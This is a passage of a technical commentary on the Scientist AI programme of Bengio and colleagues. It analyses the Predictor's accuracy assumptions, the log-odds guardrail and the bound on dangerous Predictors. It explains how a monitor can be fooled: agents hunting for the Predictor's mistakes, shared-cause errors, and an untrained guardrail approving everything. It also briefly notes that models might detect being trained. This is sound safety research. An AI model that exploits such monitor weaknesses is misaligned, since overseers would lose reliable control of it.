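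Bengio and colleagues make the Bayesian posterior the training target by requiring a loss that is zero when the Predictor returns the posterior probability for every query and positive otherwise. Such a loss is possible even though nobody can compute the posterior. Trajectory balance has the same property if training applies it to every path. The difficulty is getting near the minimum and determining how near training has come.

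In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that training an honest system "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". The 2026 paper sets out what both changes must achieve but leaves the choice of loss function open and gives no finished algorithm for preparing the data.

### The Explainer

The Predictor can answer a question directly or with help from a second network, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes latent statements that might matter, the Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over the possible cases. Bengio and colleagues say the Explainer is there to make computation more efficient and is not an independent source of truth.

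Suppose that after one normal month someone asks whether the water main will burst, and the Explainer proposes "the joint is cracked". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.037. It puts the risk of a burst at 0.6 if the statement is true and 0.0054 if it is false. The weighted average is 0.027, which is correct.

Suppose the Explainer proposes "the pipe is corroded" instead. The correct risks are 0.02 if this is true and about 0.03 if it is false, and the average is still 0.027. But to get the second figure right, the Predictor must allow for a cracked joint that nobody has mentioned. If it overlooks the joint and answers 0.001, the average drops to about 0.005. Its direct answer may well be 0.005 too, in which case the two routes agree on the wrong figure.

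Sampling adds another source of error. The paper's Explainer draws the truth values of latent statements at random, using the Predictor's probabilities. "The joint is cracked" has a probability of 0.037, so there is about a 69 per cent chance that it is false in all of ten draws. The system then estimates the risk at 0.0054, and an overseer with a threshold of 0.01 would allow the action. More draws fix this error for the cracked joint, but not for a theory with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

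Potash designed the coherence test described earlier with this system in mind, although none of the seven language models tested had Scientist AI training. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct and averaged answers clearly disagreed, the averaged one was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro's averaged answer was further off than its direct answer (1.09 against 0.75 in log-odds), mainly because the model misjudged how probable the latent statements were. More reasoning did not bring the two answers closer together. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent model and used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900.

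In Potash's test, GLM 5.3 and Gemini had the same average gap between the two routes. GLM's gap came mostly from sensitivity to wording, which averaging over several wordings would reduce, while much more of Gemini's gap persisted. A developer who plans to reduce a Predictor's errors by asking it repeatedly would need to know which kind of error it makes.

### Accuracy in the limit

The accuracy argument depends on Assumption 4.13. Under this assumption, there is a tolerance δ such that both δ and the share of deployment queries on which the Predictor's error exceeds δ shrink to zero as training continues.

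Proposition 4.14, on epistemic caution, follows from the assumption in two lines and adds little to it. An answer is overconfident at level ρ if it is within ρ/2 of certainty when the posterior is more than ρ away. Such an answer has an error above ρ/2, so the assumption makes it rare once δ is below ρ/2. For example, δ must be below one in a million to cover cases where the Predictor puts a risk below one in a million and the posterior puts it above two in a million.

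The assumption contains no rate, so it is compatible with every hardness result covered so far. A Predictor that needed 2³⁰⁰ training steps would satisfy it. If a Predictor of polynomial size could answer all queries accurately, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, so any useful rate can only apply to a restricted set of queries.

Bengio and colleagues require safety queries to receive a minimum share of training. This helps, but the minimum applies to safety queries as a group. Suppose a tenth of the training queries concern safety, and one in ten thousand of those involves a particular hazard. If the Predictor estimates the risk from that hazard at 0.005 when the posterior is 0.02, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average loss rises by only about 0.00000013.

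The assumption also uses a single distribution of deployment queries throughout training. But an agent that searches for the current Predictor's mistakes changes the distribution whenever the Predictor changes. Convergence on a fixed distribution does not cover such an agent, and the paper excludes adversarial queries from its scope.

### Margins and abstention

In Appendix C.2, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that exact inference is intractable. They say that their accuracy guarantees are explicitly asymptotic, that the Explainer reduces the error at run time, and that conservative margins and abstention deal with the remaining error.

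By Claim 4.18, if the Predictor's error is at most δ, and its answer lies inside an interval with a margin of more than δ at each end, the posterior lies inside that interval too. The error limit holds for all but a share β of queries. If β is one in a thousand and the overseer answers a million queries a day, the margin guarantees nothing for about 1,000 of them.

The paper suggests a way for the Predictor to express its own computational uncertainty. The statement "the posterior probability of a burst is below 0.01" is a mathematical claim that is true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, so the Predictor can give it a probability too. If the Predictor has not worked out the answer, it might return 0.6, and the overseer could refuse the action. Developers could train and test the Predictor on problems small enough for exact inference, but they could not check its answers on the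 large problems. A network that has overlooked a theory may be just as confident about whether the posterior is below 0.01 as about whether a burst will occur.

Small risks pose a further difficulty because the guardrail in this paper compares log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. The guardrail estimates the log-odds of harm with the answer released and with it withheld, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold amount or more. For small probabilities, this increase is almost exactly the logarithm of the ratio between the two risks.

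Suppose releasing an answer raises the risk of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The log-odds rise by 4.6, more than any sensible threshold. But a Predictor with an additive error of 0.005 could return 0.005 for both risks, and the estimated increase would be zero. The guardrail therefore needs a small relative error, but Assumption 4.13 limits only the additive error, which is enough only if δ is much smaller than the smallest risk that matters. In general, guaranteeing a relative error is NP-hard even without data.

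The guardrail treats withholding an answer as the safe option, but Bengio and colleagues note that situations where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. They also note that many individually acceptable releases might together pose an unacceptable risk. If each release raises the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01 and the increases add up, 1,000 releases raise the risk from one in a million to about 2 per cent. This could happen even with a perfect posterior, so the designers have to assume or check that it does not.

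### A safety argument that does not need accuracy

The second reply to intractability is that an inaccurate Predictor need not be malicious. Limited computation makes its answers worse but does not reward it for steering the world. This seems right, because Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, which means, roughly, that it never favours a Predictor because of what its answers cause.

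Theorem 5.26 turns this into a bound. It calls a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. The posterior, not the Predictor, supplies the probabilities for this comparison. The theorem then sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss and uses two numbers:

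- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

At every stage of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. This is because the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most C × R, so the average over bands cannot be larger. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The strength of this bound depends on how large R and C are, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither is directly computable in practice.

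### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

They expect R to be small because they think serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users gradually, the chatbot might need 100 dangerous replies approved for each, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that the theorem does not assume independence and that the 1 per cent is only illustrative.

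Appendix B gives a geometric version. Suppose a Predictor answers a million queries, 10,000 of which bear on the harm, and its errors form a vector, with one dimension per query, that points in a random direction. Those 10,000 queries will then account for about 1 per cent of the total squared error. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 2 per cent, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

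Real errors often have common causes. Suppose one Predictor in a million has never learned that conversation can harm people gradually. That Predictor makes all 10,000 mistakes at once, so R is at least one in a million. Assuming independence caused the same problem in the smaller example of the two relief valves, where it made the estimated risk 900 times too low. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric argument can fail if the errors that matter for harm lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

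Intractability makes errors more likely to share a cause. If a hidden fact is hard to infer, every question that depends on it is hard for the same reason. A Predictor that has missed a theory will underestimate every harm that only this theory predicts, even if the Predictor is not deceptive.

### Does training favour them?

Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because a consequence-invariant training process has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. The share of such Predictors could increase only through an accidental connection with something the process does respond to, such as the size of the loss gradient.

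Such a connection is easy to imagine, even if training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, because training finds easy patterns before hard ones. Suppose that one in a million Predictors in some band overlooks gradual harm before training, and that half of those in the same band overlook it afterward, because clear examples are rare and the pattern is hard to learn. C is then at least 500,000, and the bound is at least 0.5.

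To look for this, the paper proposes training many Predictors, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Researchers would also check whether quantities that influence training, such as gradients, predict which Predictors are dangerous. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but Bengio and colleagues accept that finding none would not establish it. An untrained network almost never has as low a loss as a trained one, so the share of dangerous Predictors before training is very hard to sample.

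Readers who doubt the premise about C can rely on Appendix A instead, which shows that the system is safe in the limit if the Predictor converges to the posterior and if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe. But this result again assumes convergence and gives no rate for it.

### The mistakes that the theorem leaves out

The paper excludes harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute". Intractable inference produces exactly this kind of mistake, and a single one can burst a water main. The theorem does cover honest mistakes with a common cause, but those are the most likely to make R and C large.

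This matters most when the Predictor checks another AI system's actions, which Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, describes as the near-term plan. The theorem covers harm from releasing the Predictor's own answers. An untrained Predictor that returns 0.5 for everything causes little harm this way, because its answers are useless. As a guardrail over a dangerous agent, it would approve everything, because it would give the same risk for acting and not acting, so the calculated risk would never increase. Nearly every untrained Predictor would count as dangerous in this role, and the bound could not be small because it has to hold from the first step of training. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work.

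LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, also states these limits, including the exclusion of one-off honest mistakes. It quotes Iulian Serban, a LawZero director, who calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". That claim depends on the accuracy argument, because an honest overseer will still approve a danger it fails to detect.

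*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online commentary, makes a different criticism. It argues that the 2024 harm bounds, by assuming realizability, assume away the main danger, a bad world model. It adds that nobody can enforce this assumption without already having what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The commentary finds the same pattern in the argument that Scientist AI has no goals.

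The criticism is fair, although Bengio and colleagues state the assumption openly. The 2026 paper repeats it and supports it by allowing theories in ordinary language, mathematics and programs of any length. This makes it more plausible that some theory in the set is correct, but also gives the Predictor a larger set to search. Either way, the theorem measures danger by the posterior, so a Predictor that ignores a hazard does not count as dangerous if the data contain no sign of that hazard.

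*AI Safety (2026)* proposes treating the Predictor as one layer among several, with partly independent controls around it. This is probably the most sensible way to use a Predictor whose error nobody has measured, but the controls must still work when the Predictor is wrong. A pressure-relief valve works whether or not anyone predicted a burst, but a second network trained on the same data may miss the same theories as the Predictor.

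### What existed by late 2026

LawZero had money and computing power by then, but its published work was still mostly theory. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA and called them essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. In September, Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

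None of the works described on LawZero's *Research* page in late November reports results from a trained Predictor. The one experimental study there found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activations, and often identify the affected sentence perfectly. This is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is being trained, but not to how well it approximates a posterior.

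The 2026 paper's list of future work includes approximating the posterior efficiently with calibrated uncertainty, testing epistemic caution, and estimating R for specific harms. Bengio and colleagues do not plan to start the Predictor from an existing language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one with their methods could provide early evidence.

*From Prompts to Posteriors (2026)* shows what a suitable test could look like. It measures how far language models' probabilities differ from exact Bayesian results, whether a bettor could exploit contradictions among those probabilities, and whether the errors lead to worse choices of experiment. Researchers could run the same test on a trained Predictor using small problems. To test an overseer, they would also need to include theories with very low posteriors and questions chosen to try to make the Predictor fail.

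The table sets each part of the two programmes against the hardness result that bears on it most.

| Programme | Quantity computed | Hardness result | Reply | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI: learned world model | Posterior over theories | With data, guaranteeing any additive error below 0.5 is NP-hard | GFlowNets and sequential Monte Carlo improve with more computation | No error bound after a finite time, which is level 6 |
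| Guaranteed safe AI: verifier | Upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to the world model | Comparing a probability with a threshold is PP-complete, and some correct bounds have no short proof unless NP = coNP | Automate the search for proofs, restrict the model and approve short periods | Safe actions refused, and correct proofs about a wrong model |
| Scientist AI: accuracy | Posterior probability of any statement, and the increase in the log-odds of harm | No polynomial-size network can answer every query unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, and guaranteeing a relative error is NP-hard even without data | Convergence in the limit, with margins and abstention until then | No rate, no measured margin, and possible overconfidence on rare queries |
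| Scientist AI: safety | Upper bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor | None directly, because the theorem does not need an accurate posterior | Dangerous Predictors are rare, and training does not favour them | R and C unmeasured, isolated honest mistakes excluded, and agents built around the Predictor not covered |
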